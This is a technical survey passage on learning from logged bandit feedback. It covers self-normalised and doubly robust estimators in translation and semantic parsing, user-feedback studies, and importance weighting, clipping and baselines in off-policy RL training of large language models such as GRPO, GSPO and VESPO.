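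The paper doesn't support deterministic logging for evaluation, and assumes that an operator would divert a little traffic to stochastic logging instead. Even with stochastic logging, its estimates of the BLEU score of the system tuned on references, made from 10,000 sampled translations, were poor. The self-normalised estimate was 4.00 points too high on TED and 7.78 too low on news. The doubly robust estimates were 7.98 and 6.63 points too high, respectively, and tuning the scale reduced these errors to 6.07 and 0.95. Most of these errors are several times larger than the improvements from training.

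### Exploration through varied inputs

Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of input sentences made up for the lack of random outputs. They cite an earlier comparison in online advertising, in which changes in users and pages varied the chosen advertisements enough for learning to work without deliberate randomness.

A deterministic translation system can translate the same word differently depending on the surrounding words. For example, it may translate the German word *Schloss* as "castle" in one sentence and "lock" in another. The log then contains ratings for both translations, and a model that scores phrases can learn which contexts suit each one. This requires inputs to share features. In the four-entry log, every input has its own parameters, so a rating for one input has no effect on the others.

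This variety also has limits. If the system translates *Schloss* as "castle" in every sentence, the log never contains a rating for "lock", however long it grows. Lawrence and colleagues offer the idea as a conjecture, and the similar results from the two kinds of log are only indirect evidence for it.

### A parser trained on human feedback

Recalculating S over the whole log at every step is too slow for a neural network, so Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, recalculate it only occasionally. Their semantic parser answers questions by turning them into queries to OpenStreetMap, a map database.

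Let θ be the network's current parameters and θ′ its parameters when S was last calculated. For a batch of m entries the objective is

$$\hat V_{\text{delayed}} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^m r_b\,h_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h_{\theta'}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The denominator covers the whole log but stays constant between updates. Lawrence and Riezler recalculated it about four times per pass through the log.

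They also collected more detailed feedback. Few people can read the query language, and it is often impractical to check an answer, such as a count of 951 hotels in Paris. Their interface therefore turned each query into short statements about, for example, the town, the type of place and the kind of question, and users marked each statement right or wrong. A script then transferred the marks to the corresponding tokens, the units from which the parser builds a query. Nine users rated 995 parses, taking an average of 16.4 seconds each, and marked 531 of them as entirely correct.

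The token-level objective adds up log-probabilities, so each token can have its own reward:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}\,\log h(y_{ij} \mid y_{i,<j},\, x_i)$$

The reward $r_{ij}$ is 1 for a right token and 0 for a wrong one. Lawrence and Riezler (2018) explain in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* that training encourages the right tokens and ignores the wrong ones.

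The original parser had learned from 2,000 questions paired with correct queries. Besides the human ratings, Lawrence and Riezler simulated ratings for 22,765 parses by comparing each parse with the correct query. The table gives the change in F1, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that are correct.

| | 995 human ratings | 22,765 simulated ratings |
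|---|---|---|
| Original parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Ordinary training on fully correct parses only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Reward times probability | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Reward times probability, delayed normaliser | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token feedback | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token feedback, delayed normaliser | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The paper's text gives the largest gain as 7.45, but the reported scores of 64.41 and 57.45 differ by 6.96. With human ratings, the gain of 0.99 is roughly 20 more correct answers on 2,000 test questions. The method with this gain was significantly better than the original parser and ordinary training on fully correct parses, but not significantly better than the other methods. Most of the corrected queries had used the wrong map label. For a question about florists in Manchester, for example, the original parser had searched for land set aside for shops.

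The best way to measure the value of token feedback is to compare it with ordinary training on fully correct parses, because both use log-probabilities and token feedback adds the correct parts of the faulty parses. The difference is 0.32 points with human ratings and 0.63 with simulated ones. On the simulated log, token feedback scores 2.05 points higher than reward times probability, but that difference also includes the effect of switching to log-probabilities.

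### What the delayed normaliser changes

Lawrence and Riezler concede that the delayed version loses its formal justification as a control variate, but they write that it keeps the desirable properties of normalising over the whole log. Its gradient shows that it loses the most important one. If $s_i$ is an entry's share of the total weight, the gradient of the true self-normalised estimate is

$$\nabla \hat V_{SN} = \sum_i s_i\,\big(r_i - \hat V_{SN}\big)\,\nabla\log h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

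The subtracted $\hat V_{SN}$ comes from differentiating the denominator, and it makes training push down outputs with below-average rewards. In the delayed version the denominator is a constant, S′, so there is nothing to subtract:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{delayed}} = \frac{1}{S'}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_b r_b\,h(y_b \mid x_b)\,\nabla\log h(y_b \mid x_b)$$

This is the gradient of reward times probability, divided by S′. In the deterministic four-entry log, with every output starting at a probability of 0.1, the factors that multiply the gradients of the log-probabilities are:

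| | Correct logged output | Each wrong logged output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward times probability | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Delayed normaliser | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| True self-normalisation | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |

The delayed normaliser, S′, makes the step ten times larger, but the step still raises the probability of the wrong outputs. Recalculating S′ changes the size of later steps, not their direction, so the learner can still improve its objective by copying the logged outputs.

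In the parser experiment, there was little risk of the parser learning to copy bad outputs. A faulty parse had a reward of 0, so it added nothing to the reward-times-probability objective. Training on that objective therefore used exactly the same parses as ordinary training on the correct ones, but weighted them differently. Multiplying by the probability reduces the influence of parses that still have low probability under the network, which may explain why reward times probability gained only 4.35 points on the simulated log, compared with 5.77 for ordinary training. Dividing by the average probability compensates for this on average, and the gain rises to 5.46.

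Changes in step size are therefore a plausible explanation for the normaliser's benefit. Lawrence and Riezler also varied how often they recalculated it in the token-level experiment. F1 was 63.85 without the normaliser, 63.82 when it was calculated once at the start, 64.26 when it was updated once per pass, and 64.41 when it was updated four times per pass. A constant factor made almost no difference, but a changing one may have acted like a learning-rate schedule. The optimiser complicates this account, because they used Adadelta, which largely cancels a constant factor by scaling each step to the size of recent gradients. They also shortened any gradient above a fixed limit, which happens more often when the gradients are larger. Comparing the two objectives at matched step sizes would help to settle the question. Only the difference between four updates per pass and a single calculation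 was statistically significant, so the case for any benefit over plain token feedback is weak.

The gains show that a parser can improve from a deterministic log. They are not evidence that self-normalisation prevented propensity overfitting, because the delayed version has no term that could prevent it. Subtracting the average reward from each reward would restore most of the missing term, and Kreutzer and colleagues recommend doing this to discourage poor outputs.

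### Feedback from real users

Logs from actual customers proved much harder to use. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish and customers had rated from one to five stars. Their starting system scored 28.38 BLEU. Training on the ratings with self-normalisation over small batches gave 28.19, and adding a reward model gave 28.41. Self-normalisation also gave 28.19 when they shuffled the ratings among the translations, so the real ratings were no more useful than randomly assigned ones.

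The same methods worked on product titles with simulated ratings, reaching 30.19 and 31.11, compared with 28.20 when those ratings were shuffled. The quality of the ratings therefore seems to explain most of the failure. Three bilingual experts who rated 1,000 of the titles agreed little with one another, and their average ratings showed no correlation with the customers'. Customers may have been rating the product or the purchase rather than the translation. The poor ratings also made the reward model unreliable. It predicted a 1.49-point improvement for the system trained with it, but it greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

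Kreutzer and colleagues gained far more by treating the logged translations as correct. Training on all of them gave 34.47 BLEU, and training only on those rated five stars gave 34.35. A random subset of the same size gave 34.16, which was not significantly different. The system had never seen product titles before, so it benefited mainly from seeing examples of them. An improvement over a baseline trained on another domain is therefore weak evidence that the feedback itself helped, unless shuffling the feedback removes the gain.

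Clicks in eBay's search gave a more useful signal. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded words that matched the query. This method scored 34.52 BLEU, and its titles matched the queries much better than the other systems' titles did. The reward can score any translation of the title, including translations that no customer saw, so the learner no longer depends on a single logged output.

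Later studies have used other kinds of feedback on text. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots on logged conversations, with rewards based on signs such as laughter and positive sentiment. They identify over-optimistic reward estimates as a central difficulty. Their method received better ratings from 80 users than earlier offline methods did. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a model that learns, without annotators, from implicit feedback in its past interactions with people.

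Discarding negative feedback can also reduce accuracy. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models to choose among listed options, using simulated right-or-wrong feedback on the option chosen. With 5,000 entries from a banking dataset, training on both right and wrong choices raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over training on the right ones alone. Weighting by propensity gave no further benefit on this log, as expected when a model predicts outcomes directly and can represent them well.

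With much larger logs, developers can train a reward model and then use it to score new outputs from the system being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) takes this approach with Meta's chatbot. Developers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart, then used it to train the chatbot alongside separate models of helpfulness and safety.

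## Training large language models on stored or outdated samples

Large language models often learn from their own responses, but those responses usually come from a slightly older version of the model. In a typical system, the model generates a large batch of responses, a program or reward model scores them, and training makes several updates, each on a different part of the batch. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an outdated model, which is now the logging policy. According to Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, developers accept this because scoring a response can take minutes or hours if it involves running code, browsing the web or asking people, so discarding responses after one update would waste too much work.

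The logs used to train language models differ from those in earlier sections in two ways. The logged outputs can be thousands of tokens long, which makes importance weights very uneven. Developers can also replace the log during training, which limits how far a learner can exploit it.

### The weight of a long response

A language model generates a response one token at a time, so its probability is a product of token probabilities. The importance weight is therefore a product too:

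$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{h_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the logging policy chooses each token from two options with equal probability, and the target policy gives one of them a probability of 0.55. The token ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9. A 100-token response that contains only the favoured option has a weight of about 13,800, and one that contains only the other has a weight of about 0.00003. Such extreme responses almost never occur, but the weights of ordinary responses also spread out quickly with length.

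| Tokens in the response | Expected weight | Median weight | Expected squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0066 | 21,000 |

The last column is roughly the number of logged responses that give as much information as one response from the target policy. It grows exponentially with response length. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance $c$, the weight of a response of $T$ tokens has variance $(1 + c)^T - 1$. In this example $c$ is only 0.01. They train models on mathematical problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, a length at which the same $c$ would give a variance of about 4 × 10³⁴.

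The mean weight S also becomes hard to interpret. When responses are 1,000 tokens long, half of its expected value comes from fewer than one response in a thousand, each with a weight of about 150 or more. A batch of a few hundred responses usually contains none of these, and S then averages about 0.5. In a large log of short outputs, an S of 0.5 would be a warning sign, but here it occurs for a harmless policy chosen in advance.

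Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards, but it can't restore the lost information. If 999 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 13,800, that one response has 93 per cent of the total weight and the effective sample size is about 1.15. Training also slows down, because the gradient multiplies each response's share of the weight by the difference between its reward and the estimate. That product is small for the dominant response, whose reward nearly equals the estimate, and for the others, which each have very little of the weight.

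### Ratios for tokens, prefixes and turns

Most current methods avoid the full weight. For a response of 100 tokens in which all the token ratios are equal, the common alternatives give the 50th token these weights:

| Weight on the 50th token | Formula | All ratios 1.1 | All ratios 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence weight | $ρ_1 \cdots ρ_{100}$ | 13,781 | 0.00003 |
| Cumulative ratio | $ρ_1 \cdots ρ_{50}$ | 117 | 0.005 |
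| Token ratio | $ρ_{50}$ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length-normalised ratio | $(ρ_1 \cdots ρ_{100})^{1/100}$ | 1.1 | 0.9 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, uses the token ratio, which corrects for how often the new model would choose the token after the preceding text but ignores how often it would have written that text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the resulting gradient error by a multiple of $e^D - 1$, where D is the sum of the absolute values of the log-ratios. For the response with all ratios equal to 1.1, D is 9.5 and $e^D - 1$ is about 13,780, so the bound is useful only when the two models are very close.

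The proposed method reduces D by testing each token. It accepts the logged token with probability ρ/M, where M is the highest ratio that any possible token would have at that point. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, as if the new model had chosen them, and rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratio. The accepted tokens follow the new model's distribution, but the combination of accepted and rejected tokens is biased. In the coin-toss example, M is 1.1, so the method always accepts the favoured option and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1.1. The other option gets an average weight of about 0.98 instead of 0.9. D is therefore lower partly because the method leaves out most of the correction.

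Zhang and colleagues recommend the cumulative ratio, which for the 50th token leaves out the ratios of all later tokens. Those tokens can't affect how likely the model was to reach the 50th, and their ratios have an expected product of 1, so leaving them out reduces variance without adding bias. The proof assumes that each token's score depends only on the text up to that token. In training, however, Zhang and colleagues give every token the score of the finished response. The cumulative ratio for the 50th token then corrects the text up to that token but not the text after it, so the token is judged by how well the old model would have continued from it.

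GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works on whole sequences, uses the length-normalised ratio, which keeps the numbers small by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *VESPO* that this introduces a length-dependent bias. If every token ratio is 1.1, the true weight is 2.6 for a response of ten tokens and 13,781 for one of 100 tokens, but the normalised ratio is 1.1 for both. Averaging the normalised ratios would also hide a problem that S is meant to reveal, because they stay close to 1 even when the true weights are very large.

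In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) calculate a length-normalised ratio for each turn of an agent that alternates between writing and using tools. They describe a failed run that instead used a ratio for each token to train a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. Shortly before step 250, the ratios of the tokens that mark the required output format began to vary widely. Between steps 250 and 300, the share of valid tool calls collapsed, and the gradient then became extremely large. These tokens mattered little for the reasoning, but tool calls failed without them. Estimates of each step's value also became unreliable during the collapse, so the run does not show how much of the damage came from the ratios alone.

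### Small errors in the propensities

All of these ratios depend on the logging policy's probabilities, and errors too small to matter for one token can multiply over a long response. One source of error is truncated sampling, in which many text generators discard unlikely tokens at each step and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the remaining tokens had 95 per cent of the probability at every step, the true propensity of each chosen token is the model's probability divided by 0.95. A log that records the model's own probabilities then makes the propensity of a 100-token response too low, and its weight too high, by a factor of about 169.

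Dividing by S does not remove this factor, because the discarded share changes from token to token and the factor therefore differs between responses. The log also has no data on what would follow a discarded token, because that token's true propensity was zero. Always choosing the most probable token is the extreme case, and it has the same consequences as deterministic logging in translation.

Mild truncation does little harm. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* sampled from the 500 most probable tokens at each step and limited responses to 512 tokens. If those 500 tokens had 99.99 per cent of the probability on average, the weight of the longest responses would be off by about 5 per cent.

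Errors also arise because developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. A consistent difference of 0.1 per cent per token changes the weight of a 1,000-token response by a factor of 2.7. Shen and colleagues note that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and the effect accumulates from layer to layer.

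Some systems do not keep the logging policy's probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that good and poor responses then have no common reference scale. Their contributions to the training loss should balance but can differ in scale, which makes training unstable.

### Pushing down poor responses

Training can also leave out importance weights and apply REINFORCE directly to old responses. With a reward r and a baseline b, this maximises

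$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - b)\,\log h(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A response with a reward below the baseline has a negative coefficient on its log-probability, so the objective improves without limit as the response's probability falls. Suppose a poor response starts with a probability of 0.1 and a coefficient of −1. Lowering its probability to 0.01 improves the objective by 2.3, and lowering it to 0.001 adds another 2.3. With importance weights in place of the logarithm, and a propensity of 0.1, the same two steps improve the objective by 0.9 and 0.09. The weight can't fall below zero, so the gain levels off.

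When a model trains on a fixed log, it sees the same poor responses repeatedly, and each time training lowers their probabilities further, however unlikely they already are. Because all responses share the same parameters, this can eventually damage the rest of the model's output. Training on fresh responses avoids this problem because the model rarely generates a response that it has already made very unlikely.

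*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* demonstrates this with the language model Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The researchers generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, gave correct ones a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of −1, and trained the model on this fixed log for one pass. REINFORCE without weights improved the model at first, but by the end most of the model's solutions were degenerate.

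Their remedy gives good responses a constant weight of 1, so that training can quickly raise the probability of even those that the current model finds unlikely. Poor responses get their importance weight, capped at 1, so that the push against them fades as they become less likely. The model trained this way kept improving throughout the pass. It also did much better than one trained only on correct solutions, mainly because there were fewer problems that it almost never solved.

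Many other methods amount to a different choice of weight. Each multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward minus the baseline and by a factor that depends on the importance weight w. The table gives this factor for single-token responses that have become ten times less likely (w = 0.1) or ten times more likely (w = 10). When a response's probability has not changed, the factor is 1 in every row.

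| Method | Good response, w = 0.1 | Good response, w = 10 | Poor response, w = 0.1 | Poor response, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weighting | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| REINFORCE without weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio clipping, as in GRPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tapered weights | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| VESPO | 0.15 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Ratio clipping, which GRPO takes from the older method PPO, is one-sided. Training stops raising a good token's probability once its ratio exceeds 1.2 and stops lowering a poor token's probability once its ratio is below 0.8, but it can still reverse a change in the wrong direction. If the outputs in the four-entry log were single tokens, a learner would gain nothing by raising a weight above 1.2, whereas under the plain estimate it would gain by raising the weight up to 10. The limit is much weaker for long responses, because the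 token ratios multiply. If a hundred tokens each have a ratio of 1.2, the whole response has a weight of about 83 million.

Clipping also wastes data when the log is fixed. In the mathematics experiment, PPO soon stopped improving because the ratios for most of the data had moved outside the permitted range. Clipping the cumulative ratio with fixed limits has a similar effect within a single response. The ratio drifts further from 1 with every token, so later tokens reach the limit more often. Zhang and colleagues therefore widen the limits in proportion to the square root of the token's position.

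VESPO replaces the hard limits with a smooth function of the full-sequence weight:

$$\phi(w) = w^{a}\,e^{\,c(1-w)}$$

Shen and colleagues derive this form by seeking a distribution between the logging and target policies that limits the variance. They set a = 2 and c = 3 for good responses and a = 3 and c = 2 for poor ones. A response that has become far more likely has almost no further influence, so copying it brings no extra gain. Poor responses that are already unlikely also have little influence, which prevents the runaway effect of the logarithm.

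Plain importance weighting did as well as tapered weights in the standard version of the mathematics experiment, where about a third of the logged solutions were poor and the software clipped very large gradients. When the researchers raised the share of poor solutions to 60 per cent and largely removed the clipping, plain weighting made the model worse, increasing its share of bad solutions from 12 per cent before training to 31 per cent by the end. Tapered weights still improved the model under these conditions.

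### How low the baseline should be

Without importance weights, the baseline determines which policy training reaches. Arnal and colleagues work this out for a model with a separate parameter for every response. Let V₀ be the logging policy's average reward. If the baseline b is below V₀, training converges to

$$h(y) = \frac{\max\{0,\; h_0(y)\,(r(y) - b) - \tau\}}{V_0 - b}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an input from the four-entry example, with rewards of 2 and 1, V₀ is 1.1. A baseline of 0 again gives the correct output a probability of 2/11, while a baseline of 0.5 gives it 1/4 and a baseline of 1 gives it 1. Raising the baseline helps here because the logging policy tries every output equally often.

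A baseline equal to V₀ can do lasting harm if the best response is rare. Suppose a logging policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 1.5 and 0, so its average reward V₀ is 0.75. With a baseline of 0, training converges to probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The average reward rises to 1.1, and later rounds with fresh samples can increase B's share further. With a baseline equal to V₀, the formula no longer applies, and all the probability goes to the response with the highest $h_0(r - b)$, which is A, with 0.15 against 0.075 for B. The average reward is then only 1, and fresh samples can't help because the model never generates B again.

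Arnal and colleagues prove that each round improves the policy, or at least does not worsen it, as long as the baseline stays below the logging policy's average reward. The more updates a model receives before it generates new responses, the lower the baseline must be to keep good but rare responses. A very low baseline is safe but slows learning. Their results from simulated bandit problems and from training models with 3 and 8 billion parameters are consistent with this.

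BanditNet's results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, because the baselines that worked well there were all below the logging policy's average reward. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides mixed evidence from a comparison on outdated responses. A method with a lowered baseline averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 per cent for GRPO, but GRPO did better on the three competition sets and worse on the other four.

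The tapered method works best with baselines above the average, which at first seems to contradict the theory. The researchers describe the baseline as a way to change the effective share of good responses. If p is the actual share and the rewards are 1 and −1, the effective share is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{1 + (1-2p)\,b}$$

Accuracy was highest when this share was between 10 and 20 per cent, whether 10 or 50 per cent of the solutions in the log were correct. When 50 per cent were correct, the average reward was 0 and the best baseline was between 0.6 and 0.8. One likely reason for the difference from the theory is that the tapered weights already keep the probability of poor responses from falling without limit, which makes a high baseline less dangerous. The model also made only one pass through the log, while the theory describes the end result of training.

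In these experiments, changing the baseline changed test accuracy considerably, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward still matters for large language models.

### Subtracting the mean reward of a group

GRPO uses a separate baseline for each prompt instead of one for all prompts. It generates a group of responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Easy and hard prompts therefore have different baselines, which addresses the problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues raised about BanditNet.

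With importance weights and no clipping, the objective for a group of G responses is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\,w_i$$

Subtracting the group's average reward from each reward makes the objective the covariance between rewards and weights within the group. Adding the same amount to every weight leaves this covariance unchanged, so a learner can't gain by raising the probability of all the logged responses equally. The learner can still gain by taking probability away from responses with below-average rewards, even if that probability goes to responses outside the log. Most logs of user feedback don't allow this baseline because they contain only one response per prompt. The average is then that response's own reward, so every difference is zero.

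Cao and colleagues ask when updates of this kind leave the best policy unchanged, which is the least one would expect of a training method. They find two possibilities. One is to use full-sequence weights, with all their variance. The other is to penalise distance from a reference model and subtract the right baseline. The penalised reward of a response is

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{h(y)}{h_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

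and the policy with the highest average penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to $h_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/β}$. Under that policy, the penalised reward is the same for every response. In the four-entry example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the correct output has a probability of 0.232 and each wrong one has 0.085. The penalised rewards are 2 − log 2.32 and 1 − log 0.85, which both equal 1.16.

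If training subtracts the group's average penalised reward, the difference under the best policy is therefore zero for every response, whichever responses the log contains. Training then leaves that policy unchanged and needs no propensities. Like reward prediction, the method is action-stable. Cao and colleagues show that the update minimises the variance of the penalised reward within each group, and that a value-based method has the same solution.

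But this method has the same weakness as dividing by S. Multiplying the probabilities of all logged responses to a prompt by the same factor changes their penalised rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. Suppose the log contains the correct response and one wrong response to a prompt. The variance is zero for a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.232 and 0.085, and also for one that gives them 0.00232 and 0.00085 and puts the remaining 99.7 per cent on unscored responses. The guarantee that Cao and colleagues prove therefore requires a log that covers the responses of every policy the learner could choose.

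Lowering the baseline slightly below the average reduces this freedom. This adds a term that raises the log-probability of every logged response, as ordinary training on examples does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also interprets the lower baseline as imitation of older responses. With this term, Cao and colleagues need the log to cover only the policy they compare the result against. The amount to subtract from the average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Both guarantees assume that the same tokens always lead to the same next state, which holds for plain text but not for an agent whose search results may change.

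### Fresh samples and the number of updates

Unlike a fixed log, a fresh batch contains the consequences of moving probability away from the logged responses. The policy that gives the first input's correct output a probability of 0.01 and otherwise chooses wrong, unlogged outputs has the best possible self-normalised estimate on the original four entries. If the same policy generates a new log for the four inputs, every weight is 1 and the average loss is about −1.0025, so the next updates penalise the wrong outputs.

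The harm from propensity overfitting should therefore depend on how far the policy moves before the next batch, and so on the number and size of the updates. This is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental result. Fresh samples will rarely help recover a good response that earlier updates have made extremely unlikely, such as response B above, because new batches will almost never contain it.

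Shen and colleagues measured accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks while varying the number of updates per batch. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, GRPO averaged 54.0 per cent with 4 updates per batch, 57.0 with 8 and 51.1 with 16. The rise from 4 to 8 is unexpected, unlike the decline at 16. The comparison also varies batch size, because each update used the same number of responses, so a batch for 16 updates was four times as large as one for 4. SAPO, which gradually reduces the influence of token ratios as they become more extreme, collapsed above 32 updates per batch, while VESPO remained stable at 64.

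With eight updates per batch, the average accuracies for three models were:

| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (token ratios, clipped) | 26.8 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| GSPO (length-normalised ratios, clipped) | 26.7 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| SAPO (token ratios, reduced gradually) | 24.5 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| VESPO (full-sequence weights, reduced gradually) | 28.3 | 60.9 | 70.0 |

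VESPO leads by a large margin only on the mixture-of-experts model, where mismatched software adds most to the effect of outdated samples. Shen and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint by average accuracy, so a run that collapsed after a good start can still score well.

None of these results includes S or a test for propensity overfitting. Accuracy and gradient size can't distinguish propensity overfitting from high variance, since both grow as the policy moves away from the logging policy. A more direct test would compare a policy's estimated reward on its last training batch, after reweighting, with the reward of its fresh responses to the same prompts. Repeating the test with a constant added to every reward would show whether the gap depends on the zero point, as it did for POEM. For long responses, the reweighted estimate would be reliable only if the policy were no more than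 a few small updates away from the logging policy.
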